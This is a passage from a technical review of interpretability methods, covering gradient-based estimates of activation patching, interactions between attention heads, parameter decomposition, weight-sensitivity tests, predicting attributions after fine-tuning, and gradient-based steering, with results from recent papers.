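Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B and the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, starting with the largest estimates on each prompt, and measured the errors in those estimates. On 100 new prompts, they corrected a head's average estimated effect by adding its average measured error, without patching anything on those prompts. They also chose which estimates to verify by predicting the size of each head's error from its current estimate and its earlier errors.

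The table gives the change in error, so negative numbers are improvements. The second column compares with the uncorrected averages. The last two columns compare with verifying the largest estimates, given the same total compute over a projected 10,000 prompts.

| Task and model | Average effects | Single prompts, 16 heads verified | Single prompts, 128 heads verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, Qwen3-8B | +5% | −12% | −7% |
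| Mary and John, Qwen2.5-7B | +52% | +29% | −12% |
| Factual, Qwen3-8B | −75% | +20% | −2% |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-7B | −79% | +18% | +2% |
| Agreement, Qwen3-8B | −19% | −3% | −4% |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | −25% | −2% | −3% |

The correction greatly improved the averages on the factual task, where a head's error on one half of the calibration prompts predicted its error on the other half (correlation about 0.8). The improvements on subject–verb agreement could be due to chance. On the Mary and John task, the correction made the averages for Qwen2.5-7B much worse.

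Zhang and colleagues suspect *selection bias*. They had patched a head only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest, and the estimate's error on those prompts may not be typical. Suppose the exact effect is 0.2 below the estimate on the fifth of prompts where the estimate is largest, and 0.1 above it on the rest. The exact effect is then 0.04 above the estimate on average, but 0.2 below it on the patched prompts. Subtracting 0.2 from every estimate would make the average 0.24 too low.

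A variant of the method supports this explanation. It replaces the exact patches with random-sign estimates of curvature, which cover every head on every calibration prompt and so avoid the selection. It reduced the error of the Mary and John averages by 33% in Qwen3-8B and 8% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the factual task, it reduced the error by only about 46%, probably because curvature causes only part of the error that an exact patch reveals.

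Statisticians have studied the same kind of correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a few gold-standard measurements to estimate the error in many predictions, then adjusts the result. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives when an adaptive version is better than averaging the gold-standard measurements alone. For normally distributed data with n such measurements, the correlation between the predictions and the true values must be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for ten measurements and 0.1 for about a hundred.

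GUIDED-AP always adds the full average error, so it needs a higher correlation between the estimates and the exact effects to reduce variance. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above ½. The correlation is often above ½ for linear estimates of the effects of heads, but the argument also assumes a random sample of prompts, and the 1,600 patches were not a random sample.

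Learning which heads to verify was less successful. On the factual task, with a budget of 16 heads, it did worse than simple verification because the heads with the largest estimates already included most of those with the largest errors. Even when accuracy improved, the method usually found about the same share of the ten largest effects, and in some Mary and John settings that share fell by three to seven percentage points.

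The calibration is also worthwhile only when an analysis covers many prompts. In the cases where learned selection helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would break even after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 verified heads per prompt. Correcting averages would break even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. At 1,000 prompts, simple verification was better in 108 of 120 comparisons of selection methods, and no learned method was better in any. Kramár and colleagues used 120 prompts in their largest test, so an analysis of ordinary size would benefit more from extra patches than from calibration.

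### Changing several components at once

GUIDED-AP estimates the effect of changing one component while the others stay fixed. Steering a model or testing a circuit often means changing several components together. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats the prediction of such changes as a set of equations:

y = Ax + w

Each row of the matrix A lists how far one intervention moves each component. The vector x holds the components' unknown effects, y holds the measured responses, and w holds the part of the responses that the sum of separate effects doesn't account for. The name comes from network tomography, which infers traffic inside a network from measurements at its edges.

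For example, suppose the utility rises by 0.5 when a researcher changes heads 1 and 2, by 0.3 for heads 2 and 3, and by 0.4 for heads 1 and 3. If w is zero, the only solution is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three heads, although no intervention changed a head by itself. This works only if the interventions differ enough. If heads 1 and 2 always changed together, no calculation could separate their effects.

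Solving three equations for three heads takes as many interventions as removing each head separately, but if only a few of many components matter, far fewer interventions are enough. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this to find the heads behind abilities such as arithmetic and coding in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They set random subsets of heads to zero, measured accuracy, and fitted a regression that pushes most of the effects to exactly zero. This took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than removing heads one by one. Removing five of the heads they found for an ability lowered the score on a benchmark for that ability by up to 60%.

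Kramár and colleagues' subsampling also patches random subsets, but it averages the results for each component instead of solving for all components together. Both approaches treat interactions between components as noise.

A researcher who can backpropagate can compute the slopes that way instead of solving equations for them. Erramilli uses finite interventions to test how well those slopes predict larger changes.

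### Perturbations that are too small

A researcher who can run a model but not backpropagate through it has to estimate slopes from finite changes. The usual way is to apply a perturbation of size ε, measure the change in utility, and divide by ε. A smaller ε reduces the error from curvature, but dividing by a very small number magnifies any error in the measured change. Erramilli bounds the total error of one measurement by

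|w| ≤ ½Cd²ε + τ/ε + ν

where C is the largest curvature on the path, d² is the average squared length of the change in activations at ε = 1, τ limits errors such as rounding that don't shrink with the perturbation, and ν limits the remaining sampling error. The first two terms are smallest in total at

ε* = √(2τ / (Cd²))

For example, let Cd² = 2, τ = 0.0001 and ν = 0.

| ε | Curvature term | Noise term | Total |
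|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

At the best size, the two terms are equal. This is a standard result for numerical derivatives, and *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a procedure that searches for this size automatically. Erramilli's experiments don't measure C or τ, so the bound explains the trade-off but doesn't give a recommended size for any real model.

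Backpropagation computes slopes without taking a finite step, so the lower limit doesn't apply to the linear estimate itself, but it does apply when checking that estimate with very small interventions. If the measured change is about as large as the rounding error, a disagreement with the gradient doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

The curvature term is an error here only because the goal is to find the slope. Someone planning a large intervention wants to know its effect, including the curvature, so they should test it at the size they intend to use.

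### Correcting with one number

When linear estimates fail to predict the effects of a finite intervention, they may be wrong in a simple way, such as by a constant factor. Suppose the linear estimates for three heads are 0.40, 0.20 and −0.10, and the exact effects are 0.28, 0.14 and −0.07. Multiplying every estimate by a single *gain* of 0.7 corrects them all. Another network might need one gain for its Name Mover heads and another for its Negative Name Mover heads.

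Erramilli defines the *calibration dimension* of a prediction as the smallest number of fitted corrections that brings its error within a chosen tolerance on interventions not used for fitting. The researcher sets the tolerance and lists the corrections to try, from simplest to most complex. The calibration dimension is zero if the gradient already predicts well enough and one if a single gain is sufficient. Without noise, r suitably different interventions are enough to fit r corrections. The calibration dimension depends on the list and the tolerance, so it is specific to a prediction task and isn't a fixed property of the network.

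Erramilli tested a single gain on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The interventions changed random combinations of 32 components, each consisting of one layer at one token position. At the larger of two perturbation sizes, saturation made the actual responses smaller than the gradient-based predictions. The table gives each method's R² on new interventions.

| Perturbation size | Gradient alone | Gradient with one gain | Effects fitted to finite interventions |
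|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The single gain did almost as well as fitting the components' effects directly. Eight interventions were enough to calibrate it to an R² of 0.948 at the larger perturbation size. Gains fitted on other batches of sequences gave 0.959, so the correction wasn't specific to one set of inputs. These results come from one small model, though, and a gain fitted at one perturbation size may not work at another.

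Because a single positive gain doesn't change the ranking, it can't rescue a false negative.

### Testing for interactions

No gain can repair the estimates for the AND gate under denoising, because both are zero. The prediction needs a separate term for changing the two inputs together. For two components or groups P and Q, the size of this *interaction* is

I = Δ(P and Q) − Δ(P) − Δ(Q)

It takes three interventions to measure and is zero when the effects simply add.

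Erramilli measured the effects of three groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task: the three Name Movers, their eight backups and the two Negative Name Movers. Replacing the Name Movers' outputs with their averages lowered the logit gap by 0.46, and doing the same to the backups lowered it by 0.35. Replacing both groups' outputs together lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the 0.81 obtained by adding the separate effects.

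The interaction between the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers was even larger. Averaged over eight sentence patterns, removing the Name Movers lowered the gap by 0.30, and removing the Negative Name Movers raised it by 2.27. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would raise the gap by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. The Negative Name Movers suppress names that earlier heads have copied. Once the Name Movers are gone, the Negative Name Movers have much less to suppress, so removing them too has little further effect.

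Erramilli then removed 239 subsets of these 13 heads and predicted the response to each removal from the responses to the others. The simplest prediction used only the number of heads removed from each group. The table shows how much the interaction terms improved this prediction.

| Terms in the prediction | R² | Mean absolute error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group effects only | 0.752 | 0.386 |
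| With Name Movers × backups | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| With Name Movers × Negative Name Movers | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| With backups × Negative Name Movers | 0.754 | 0.386 |
| With all three interactions | 0.907 | 0.236 |

Correcting for the well-known backup effect improved the predictions only slightly, because the effect is strongest when both groups are missing entirely and most of the subsets left some heads in each group. How much an interaction matters therefore depends on which interventions are being predicted.

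These tests relied on groups that earlier researchers had identified. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing every pair takes too much compute in larger models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from a set of heads that a researcher already considers important. It measures how much removing each remaining head changes the model's output, first with the important set in place and then without it, and ranks the heads by how much the effect increases when the set is gone. This takes two removals per head, and the increase includes that head's interactions with the whole set.

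With the three Name Movers as the important set, this ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.650 for the linear estimate on the intact model and 0.665 for AtP\*'s GradDrop. When Gong and colleagues instead used sets of three other heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUC averaged 0.40.

They also ran the comparison with gradients instead of exact removals, computing AtP\* scores with and without the Name Movers. The AUC was 0.938, almost the same as with exact removals. Gradients can therefore reveal backup heads once the heads they back up are removed, but the researcher has to know which heads to remove.

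*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which doesn't require an important set. It subtracts a component's denoising effect from its noising effect, counting both as the component's contribution to the utility. The difference is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. For either input of the AND gate, noising gives a contribution of 1 and denoising gives 0, so the interaction is +1; for the OR gate, it is −1. One extra patch per component therefore shows whether its effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part it depends on.

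Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that this interaction is the product of the change in the component, the change in the rest of the network, and the average curvature between the two prompts. It should therefore be small when the prompts are similar, as Nanda had argued for the linear estimate. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects on the Mary and John task was 0.92 when the prompts differed by a swap of names. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

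Random subsets can also locate individual pairs if the equations include a column for each product of two components. Erramilli built an artificial response with 64 components, in which only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair effects were nonzero. Between 64 and 72 interventions were enough to find the right pairs, whereas testing every pair would take 2,016. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variance, however many measurements they had.

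Interactions in real networks are probably not this rare. Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with its interactions in Qwen3-8B on the Mary and John task. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions with the other 1,151 heads (the square root of the sum of their squares) was 77 times its own curvature. If these interactions were all equal in size, each would be more than twice the head's own curvature.

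Whether components interact can depend on how a researcher divides the network. Erramilli used tiny transformers compiled from programs that detect the letter A followed by B. With separate components for "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive prediction explained only about half of the variance, and adding the product of the two components made the prediction perfect. These transformers also contain a component that represents whether both conditions hold. The additive prediction was perfect without an interaction term when it included that component.

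### When adding effects is enough

Erramilli found no need for interactions in a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The utility was the model's preference for opening its reply with a refusal rather than agreement. The interventions added combinations of eight directions to the residual stream, each at a different layer. Each direction was the difference between typical activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Erramilli fitted the predictions on perturbations of two sizes and tested them on new prompts and new combinations at a size in between.

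Adding the separate effects, with corrections for perturbation size, gave predictions with an R² of 0.983. Including all 28 products of two directions raised the R² only to 0.984 and barely changed the mean absolute error.

In GPT-2, Erramilli removed attention heads that suppress or replace one another, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the interventions moved activations moderate distances along related directions. The Qwen test also used an intervention size between the two used for fitting, which makes prediction easier. Because of these differences, the contrast between the two results doesn't show that larger models have fewer interactions. Even for the directions tested in Qwen, modeling interactions could still be useful. The 95% interval for the resulting improvement in mean absolute error ran from −3.6% to +5.7%, and its upper end is just above the 5% that Erramilli had chosen in advance as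 large enough to matter.

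## Changes to the parameters of language models

Activation patching changes a model's computation on one prompt, whereas changing a weight affects every prompt and token position because the model uses the same weights throughout. Researchers change weights to find out which ones a behaviour depends on, or to predict how further training will change a model.

### One change at every position

Suppose a weight matrix W turns the vector aₜ at position t into the output oₜ = Waₜ, and an intervention adds a matrix D to W. The output at position t then changes by Daₜ, and the linear estimate adds up the contributions of all positions:

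Δ̂ = Σₜ (∂U/∂oₜ) · (Daₜ)

To first order, the weight change is therefore equivalent to a set of activation changes, one per position. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an exact version of this equivalence. If a researcher records how a weight change alters a component's output and adds that difference to the output in the unchanged network, the network makes exactly the same predictions as it would with the changed weights.

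The contributions from different tokens can cancel. If D raises the utility by 0.5 through one token and lowers it by 0.5 through another, its estimated effect is zero. Unlike an activation patch, which could target either token separately, a weight change always applies to both.

### What counts as a small change

Pruning sets weights to zero, which fixes the size of the perturbation. Other weight changes need a stated scale, because the same function can be written with differently scaled weights. For example, a ReLU neuron that outputs w₂·ReLU(w₁x) computes the same function with w₁ = w₂ = 1 as with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. For x = 1, adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 0.1 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Increasing w₂ by 10% raises the output by 0.1 in both cases.

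A common unit is the *root mean square* (RMS) of the weights in a matrix, the square root of the average of their squares. Changes stated in this unit have the same effect after multiplying one whole matrix by 10 and dividing the next by 10. The unit doesn't correct for rescaling only one neuron, because this hardly changes the RMS of a large matrix.

Ji and colleagues measured how far the weights of Pythia-1B can move before its predictions change noticeably on a task that requires closing nested brackets. They tested 33 heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They moved all the weights of one component at random and compared the new predictions with the original ones.

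| Typical change per weight, as a share of the RMS | Cases in which every random change preserved the predictions |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99.96% |
| 5% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 52% |

The criteria for preserved predictions included a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. For parameter changes of 2.5%, the average divergence differed from its leading (curvature) term by a median of 0.04%. However, averaging over opposite directions cancels the cubic term, so the curvature term probably predicts the effect of a single change less accurately.

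### Splitting the weights into components

The weights that carry out one job may be spread over many neurons and several layers. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, tries to find such groups. It writes the network's full list of weights θ as a sum of components, θ = P₁ + … + P_C, each as long as θ itself. Training adjusts the components towards three goals:

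1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Each component is simple, in the sense that its matrices have low rank.

The second goal requires estimating which components are needed for a given input. Removing component c changes the parameters by δ = −P_c, so the linear estimate of the resulting change in an output f is −∇f·P_c. The method squares this estimate, averages it over the outputs, and keeps the components with the highest scores. It then runs the network with only those components and trains them to bring its output closer to that of the original network.

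This estimate can fail even without saturation, because a network multiplies the weights of successive layers. Suppose the output is f = w₁w₂ + v, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v = 1.5. One component contains w₁ and w₂, and the other contains v. Removing the first lowers the output by 1, and removing the second lowers it by 1.5. The slope with respect to each weight is 1, so the linear estimates of these decreases are 2 and 1.5. The method would rank the first component higher, although removing the second has the larger effect.

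Another problem is that the gradient is computed with all the network's weights in place, but the method then removes nearly all the components at once. As with circuits, the interactions between the removed components can be large, and a first-order estimate leaves them out.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network stored five inputs in two dimensions. Others computed a separate function of each input with fewer neurons than inputs, either in one layer or spread over two. The method largely recovered the mechanisms, so its gradient estimates were good enough in these networks.

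In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which replaced the gradient estimates used in an earlier method. They thought the earlier method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, such as the number of components it keeps. They also argued that gradients can poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

The newer method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of one column vector and one row vector. These take much less memory than components as large as the whole network. For every piece, a small additional network looks at the current input and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

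m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays in place. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and fully removed. Training rewards low importances but penalises any difference between the output of the randomly reduced network and the original output. A piece can therefore have a low importance only if the output survives its removal, in any amount and alongside the removal of other pieces.

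Training with random factors handles the OR gate, which single patches and gradients both miss under noising. Suppose two pieces supply the inputs A = 1 and B = 1, and the output is A + B − AB. If both pieces have importance g = 0, the random factors r₁ and r₂ multiply A and B, and the output becomes 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which averages 0.75 instead of 1. The penalty on this change pushes at least one importance up. Training still uses gradients, but it computes them in randomly reduced networks as well as the intact one, which resembles averaging gradients along a path.

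On toy networks, the newer method identified the known mechanisms more accurately than the earlier one. It also avoided *shrinkage*, the earlier method's tendency to learn components that were too small, and could handle slightly larger networks. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the components, the training objective and the importance estimates together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping gradient attributions.

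### A utility without a kink

The linear estimate remains useful for screening in language models with billions of weights. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) used it to find neurons that medical language models depend on when answering multiple-choice questions. They studied four general models and six versions that developers had trained further on medical material.

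Their intervention keeps a neuron but replaces the size of each of its output weights with the average size, leaving the signs unchanged. For example, the output weights (3, −1, 0.5, −1.5) have an average size of 1.5, so they become (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5), and the perturbation is δ = (−1.5, −0.5, 1, 0).

This is a smaller change than deleting the neuron, but δ is still about 60% as long as the original weight vector if the weights follow a normal distribution around zero.

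The utility is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong answer. Shreyas and colleagues choose the strongest wrong answer in the unchanged model and keep using it even if another wrong answer later has a higher logit. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5, wrong answer B has 3, and wrong answer C has 2.9, and an intervention gradually raises C's logit by 1 without changing the others. The utility stays at 2 because B remains the comparison. If researchers instead chose the strongest wrong answer anew at each point, the utility would stay at 2 until C's logit reached 3, a tenth of the way through the intervention, and then fall to 1.1.

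The second curve has a kink where C overtakes B and the slope jumps from zero to −1. The utility isn't differentiable there, so the usual Taylor error formula doesn't cover the whole path. The slope and curvature at the start are both zero, so the kink can't be detected from them. With B held fixed, the utility is a difference between two logits and is as smooth as the network itself.

Fixing the competitor makes the utility easier to approximate but less relevant to the model's decision. In the example, the lead over the strongest competitor shrinks by 0.9, while the utility doesn't change. A measured fall in the utility is therefore a lower bound on how much that lead shrinks, and a measured rise is an upper bound on how much it grows.

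The largest search covered 663,552 neurons in AFM-4.5B. For each neuron, Shreyas and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the planned δ and took the absolute value. They kept the 256 neurons with the largest results in each layer, about 1.4% of the total. They then intervened on these neurons and retested the most promising ones on new questions. In each of the six medical models, 451 to 512 neurons reached the last test, and 38 to 66 passed.

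In MedGemma, flattening the output weights of one selected neuron lowered the gap by an average of 0.0335 on new exam questions, compared with 0.0007 for random neurons. The length of δ alone didn't explain the effect. The spread of the weight sizes determines that length, and among the neurons that reached the last test, its rank correlation with the exact effect was at most 0.24.

Shreyas and colleagues did not test how well the linear estimate ranked the neurons, and they did not measure exact effects for most of the neurons it excluded, so the number of false negatives is unknown. Selecting neurons by the absolute value of the estimate may also have wasted places on the list, because it includes neurons whose intervention raises the gap, and the next stage discards these.

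Judging a weight on only one kind of input can also be misleading. In MedGemma, interventions that lowered the gap on exam questions raised it by an average of 0.018 on questions about biomedical research. A second model, BioMed-L3, showed the same reversal.

The effects of separate interventions didn't always add up to their combined effect either. Intervening on the top neuron in MedGemma lowered the gap by 0.036, and intervening on the top eight together lowered it by 0.432. If the other seven had smaller effects separately, the eight effects would sum to less than 0.288 (eight times 0.036), so the interventions seem to have reinforced one another.

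### Random changes of 3%

*Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* by Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury (2026) uses a much smaller perturbation. Its models classify images, forecast time series or predict missing parts of proteins, so the results apply only indirectly to text models.

Wiest and colleagues wanted to find which groups of weights a model is most sensitive to on a given input, without running a backward pass for each one. They stored the gradients for a set of example inputs and predicted the sensitivities for a new input from those of similar examples. To test a selection, they changed each selected weight by 3% of the RMS weight, with random signs, then made the opposite changes to the original weights. They divided the difference between the two outputs by twice the step size and averaged the squares over many choices of signs.

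To first order, this average equals the sum of the squared gradients. For two weights with gradients 3 and 4, the four sign combinations give responses of 7, −1, 1 and −7. The average of their squares is 25, or 3² + 4². Groups with large gradients should therefore respond most strongly.

Testing the linear estimate with changes in both directions makes it look more accurate than it would for a single change. For example, if U = w + 5w² and w starts at 0, the linear estimate for adding 0.1 is a rise of 0.1, but U rises by 0.15. Subtracting 0.1 lowers U by only 0.05. Half the difference between the two outcomes is exactly 0.1, because the quadratic term cancels. The remaining error in this test comes from third and higher odd-order terms, so the bound that Wiest and colleagues derive depends on the third derivative.

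They selected 0.1% of the eligible weights in three ways: by the gradient on the input itself, by the predicted sensitivities, and by the average sensitivities over all stored examples. The first two columns of results give the sum of squared gradients in each selection as a share of the sum for the best selection. If the first-order approximation were exact, these shares would roughly determine how much the prediction closes the gap in measured response between selecting by the average sensitivities (0%) and selecting by the input's own gradient (100%).

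| Data | Average selection | Predicted selection | Expected share of the gap | Measured share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 46.8% | 71.8% | 47% | 35% |
| Oil temperatures | 55.4% | 72.9% | 39% | 47% |
| Weather | 56.3% | 74.6% | 42% | 50% |
| Proteins | 7.2% | 42.8% | 38% | 33% |

The expected shares are simple calculations from the first two columns. All four lie within the 95% intervals of the measured shares, although the one for images barely does. The gradients and the finite changes are therefore broadly consistent at 3%, but the intervals are wide (17.5% to 55.5% for proteins).

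The figures show how much the important weights vary from input to input. In the protein model, a fixed list of weights based on averages captured only 7% of the available sensitivity. The comparison can't show that the gradient finds the most responsive weights, because the selection by gradient counts as 100% by definition. Testing this would require ranking the weights by their measured responses.

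### From a small change to complete removal

Good agreement at 3% doesn't guarantee the right ranking when a researcher removes a component. Ji and colleagues provide some evidence on this in Pythia-1B. They measured the curvature of the KL divergence by scaling the output weights of each head and MLP slightly up and down, and they also set the same weights to zero. If the divergence were exactly quadratic, removing a component would have 400 times the effect of reducing its output weights by 5%.

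Across the checkpoints, the curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.98 with the effect of complete removal, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For random changes to all of a component's weights, the corresponding correlation for the average curvature was only 0.15. It rose to 0.51 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, but this was mostly due to a trend shared by the whole model, because pairing each component's curvature with the median removal effect of all components gave 0.50.

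The results probably differ because scaling the output weights down by 5% moves them one twentieth of the way to removal, whereas a random change mostly moves them in other directions. For a planned intervention, the useful small test is a scaled-down version of the same intervention.

The correlation of 0.98 was calculated across different checkpoints of the same component. It shows that the small test can reveal when a component becomes important during training, but not that the test ranks the components of one model correctly. If the test always underestimated a component's effect by the same factor, the correlation for that component would still be perfect.

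Ji and colleagues compared components at the final checkpoint using a different measure, the *local learning coefficient*, which estimates how tightly the loss constrains a component's weights near their trained values. Its rank correlation with the effect of removing a component was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings and only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

The effect of changing a group of heads remains hard to estimate, however strong the intervention is. For the eight heads in the first layer, changes in their summed curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate removal effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

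### Predicting attributions after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also makes large changes to a model's weights. An engineer who wants to update only the parts of a model that matter for a new task has to choose them before the model has learned the task. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to predict the fine-tuned model's attribution patching scores from the original model.

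A component's score is the product of two quantities, the difference X between its activations on two prompts and the gradient Y. Training changes both, so the new score is

(X + ΔX)(Y + ΔY) = XY + YΔX + XΔY + ΔXΔY

For a small update, Chen and colleagues replace ΔX and ΔY with their first-order estimates and drop the last term. This approximation is accurate only when both changes are small. For example, if X goes from 1 to 1.5 and Y from 2 to 3, the score rises from 2 to 4.5, but the first three terms add up to 4.

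They find the direction of training by briefly fine-tuning the model on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. They then multiply this small update by a factor K to approximate the entire fine-tuning run. The slope at the start would be unreliable over such a distance, so they average the score's rates of change at the start and at the extrapolated end. In the example, these rates are 2 and 3 over the full distance. Their average, 2.5, restores the missing product and gives the correct score of 4.5.

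The method assumes that training continues in a straight line, although each update depends on the parameters that earlier updates produced. It also approximates a second derivative, which would take a lot of computation, with the difference between the gradients before and after the small update. This approximation doesn't seem to be the main weakness, since it produced circuits closer to those of the fine-tuned model than the exact second derivative did.

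Averaging the two rates may also be unnecessary. Anyone who has the extrapolated weights could run attribution patching on them directly and get the score that the average only approximates. Chen and colleagues compare their method with attribution patching on the original model and after the small update, but don't report results for attribution patching on the extrapolated weights.

They tested the predictions in Mistral-7B by comparing the 50 highest-ranked components with those in a fully fine-tuned model. The table gives the overlap.

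| Task | Original model | After the small update | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Gendered pronouns | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Mary and John | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Docstring | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The prediction beat both alternatives on every task, and did so again for rankings of individual weights, with overlaps of 30% to 34%. Still, the predicted top 50 missed about two thirds of the components that mattered after fine-tuning. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the prediction was nearly all extrapolation, with the original score at least ten times smaller than the predicted change even for the highest-ranked components.

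These overlaps could overstate or understate the true accuracy. The fine-tuned model's scores are also linear estimates, not exact effects, so both rankings may miss the same components. Chen and colleagues also chose the range of K by checking which values agreed best with the fully fine-tuned model, but an engineer wouldn't have that model in advance. They later trained a small network to predict K, but its training target was the same overlap.

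The predicted scores helped with fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues updated only the top 20% of weights, accuracy on arithmetic was 98.8% with the predicted ranking, 87.2% with the ranking after the small update and 55.8% with the original ranking. Much of the benefit in this setting came from updating fewer weights, regardless of which ones, since updating a random 20% gave 43.8% and updating all the weights gave 15.7%.

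## Choosing where to steer a model

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A common steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as sentences about "he" and the same sentences about "she". The researcher chooses the perturbation, rather than taking it from a second prompt as in activation patching, so the gradient can help decide which layer to change and the vector's direction and size.

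### A step along the gradient

Let q be the gradient of the utility U with respect to the activations at one layer. Among perturbations of the same length, the one along q has the largest linear estimate. If δ = αq, the predicted gain is

U(a + αq) − U(a) ≈ q·(αq) = α‖q‖²

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) apply this to models that choose actions. They tested a small network that moves through a grid, networks that predict human chess moves, and simulated football teams, but no language models. The utility is the average reward for some behaviour, such as taking the upper of two routes to a goal. To compute q, they record the model's actions, weight the gradient of each action's log-probability by how far the reward that followed was above average, and average the weighted gradients. They then add the same multiple of q at every step.

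The gradient gives a direction to steer in at the point where the two routes separate, because the log-probabilities of the two actions already have different gradients there. The model's activations are the same at that point whichever route it goes on to take, and differ only once it is on one of them, so a difference in activations can't provide a direction. The unsteered model took the upper route 43% of the time, compared with 41% when steered with activation differences and 82% when steered along the gradient.

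### How far the output moves

A larger α increases the predicted gain, but it also changes the model's other behaviour. Poupart and colleagues therefore set a budget for the KL divergence between the original and the steered action probabilities. The divergence has no first-order term at α = 0, so the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ α² qᵀFq

Here F is the Fisher information matrix. If g is the gradient of an action's log-probability at this layer, qᵀFq is the average of (g·q)² over the actions the model might take. It measures how strongly a step along q changes their probabilities. For a budget of ε, the formula gives a strength of

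α = √(2ε / (qᵀFq))

Suppose a model chooses between two actions with equal probability, and steering adds 0.4 to one action's logit. The quadratic estimate of the divergence is 0.02, which is almost exactly right. If steering adds 4, the estimate is 2, but the true divergence is about 1.3.

### A larger gradient with a smaller gain

Based on the formula α‖q‖², one could compute the gradient at every layer and steer where it is longest. Poupart and colleagues warn that this method takes little compute but only narrows down the choice of layer, because layers also differ in activation scale, number of dimensions, curvature and effect on the model's other behaviour. The table compares two invented layers with a KL budget of 0.02.

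| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient, ‖q‖ | 4 | 2 |
| qᵀFq | 256 | 4 |
| Strength α that uses the whole budget | 0.0125 | 0.1 |
| Predicted gain, α‖q‖² | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At equal α, steering at layer A has four times the predicted gain of steering at layer B, but 64 times the KL divergence. When both are limited to the same KL divergence, steering at layer B has twice the predicted gain of steering at layer A.

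Gradient length also depends on how a layer is scaled. Shrinking its activations tenfold and enlarging the next layer's weights tenfold makes the gradient ten times longer, but doesn't change the predicted gain for a given KL budget.

Under a KL budget, the best direction is F⁻¹q, which generally differs from q. It gives less weight to directions that change the output a lot for little gain. Its predicted gain is √(2ε·qᵀF⁻¹q). Poupart and colleagues derive this direction but leave steering along it to future work.

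Their chess experiments partly support the warning. They made separate steering vectors for three tactics, each with a KL budget of 0.1, and measured how much each vector raised the log-probability of the correct move. When all three vectors were applied at the single layer with the strongest gradients, the average gain was 0.416. When each tactic had its own layer, assigned to maximise the combined gradient length, the gain was 0.356. Swapping the tactics among those layers raised the gain to 0.388. Gradient length therefore worked well for choosing one shared layer, but poorly for deciding which tactic to assign to which layer.

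### Setting the site and the strength

Poupart and colleagues use the site formulas only as diagnostics. They say they chose the final site and strength on validation data and measured the results on separate test data. In the grid, they compared six sites, each at the strength that worked best on validation data. The model took the upper route 78% to 81% of the time when steered at one layer, and 86% when steered at both hidden layers, after their activation functions. They chose to steer at both layers in their main experiments. However, they justify this choice with percentages from test data, so the main result may be slightly too favourable.

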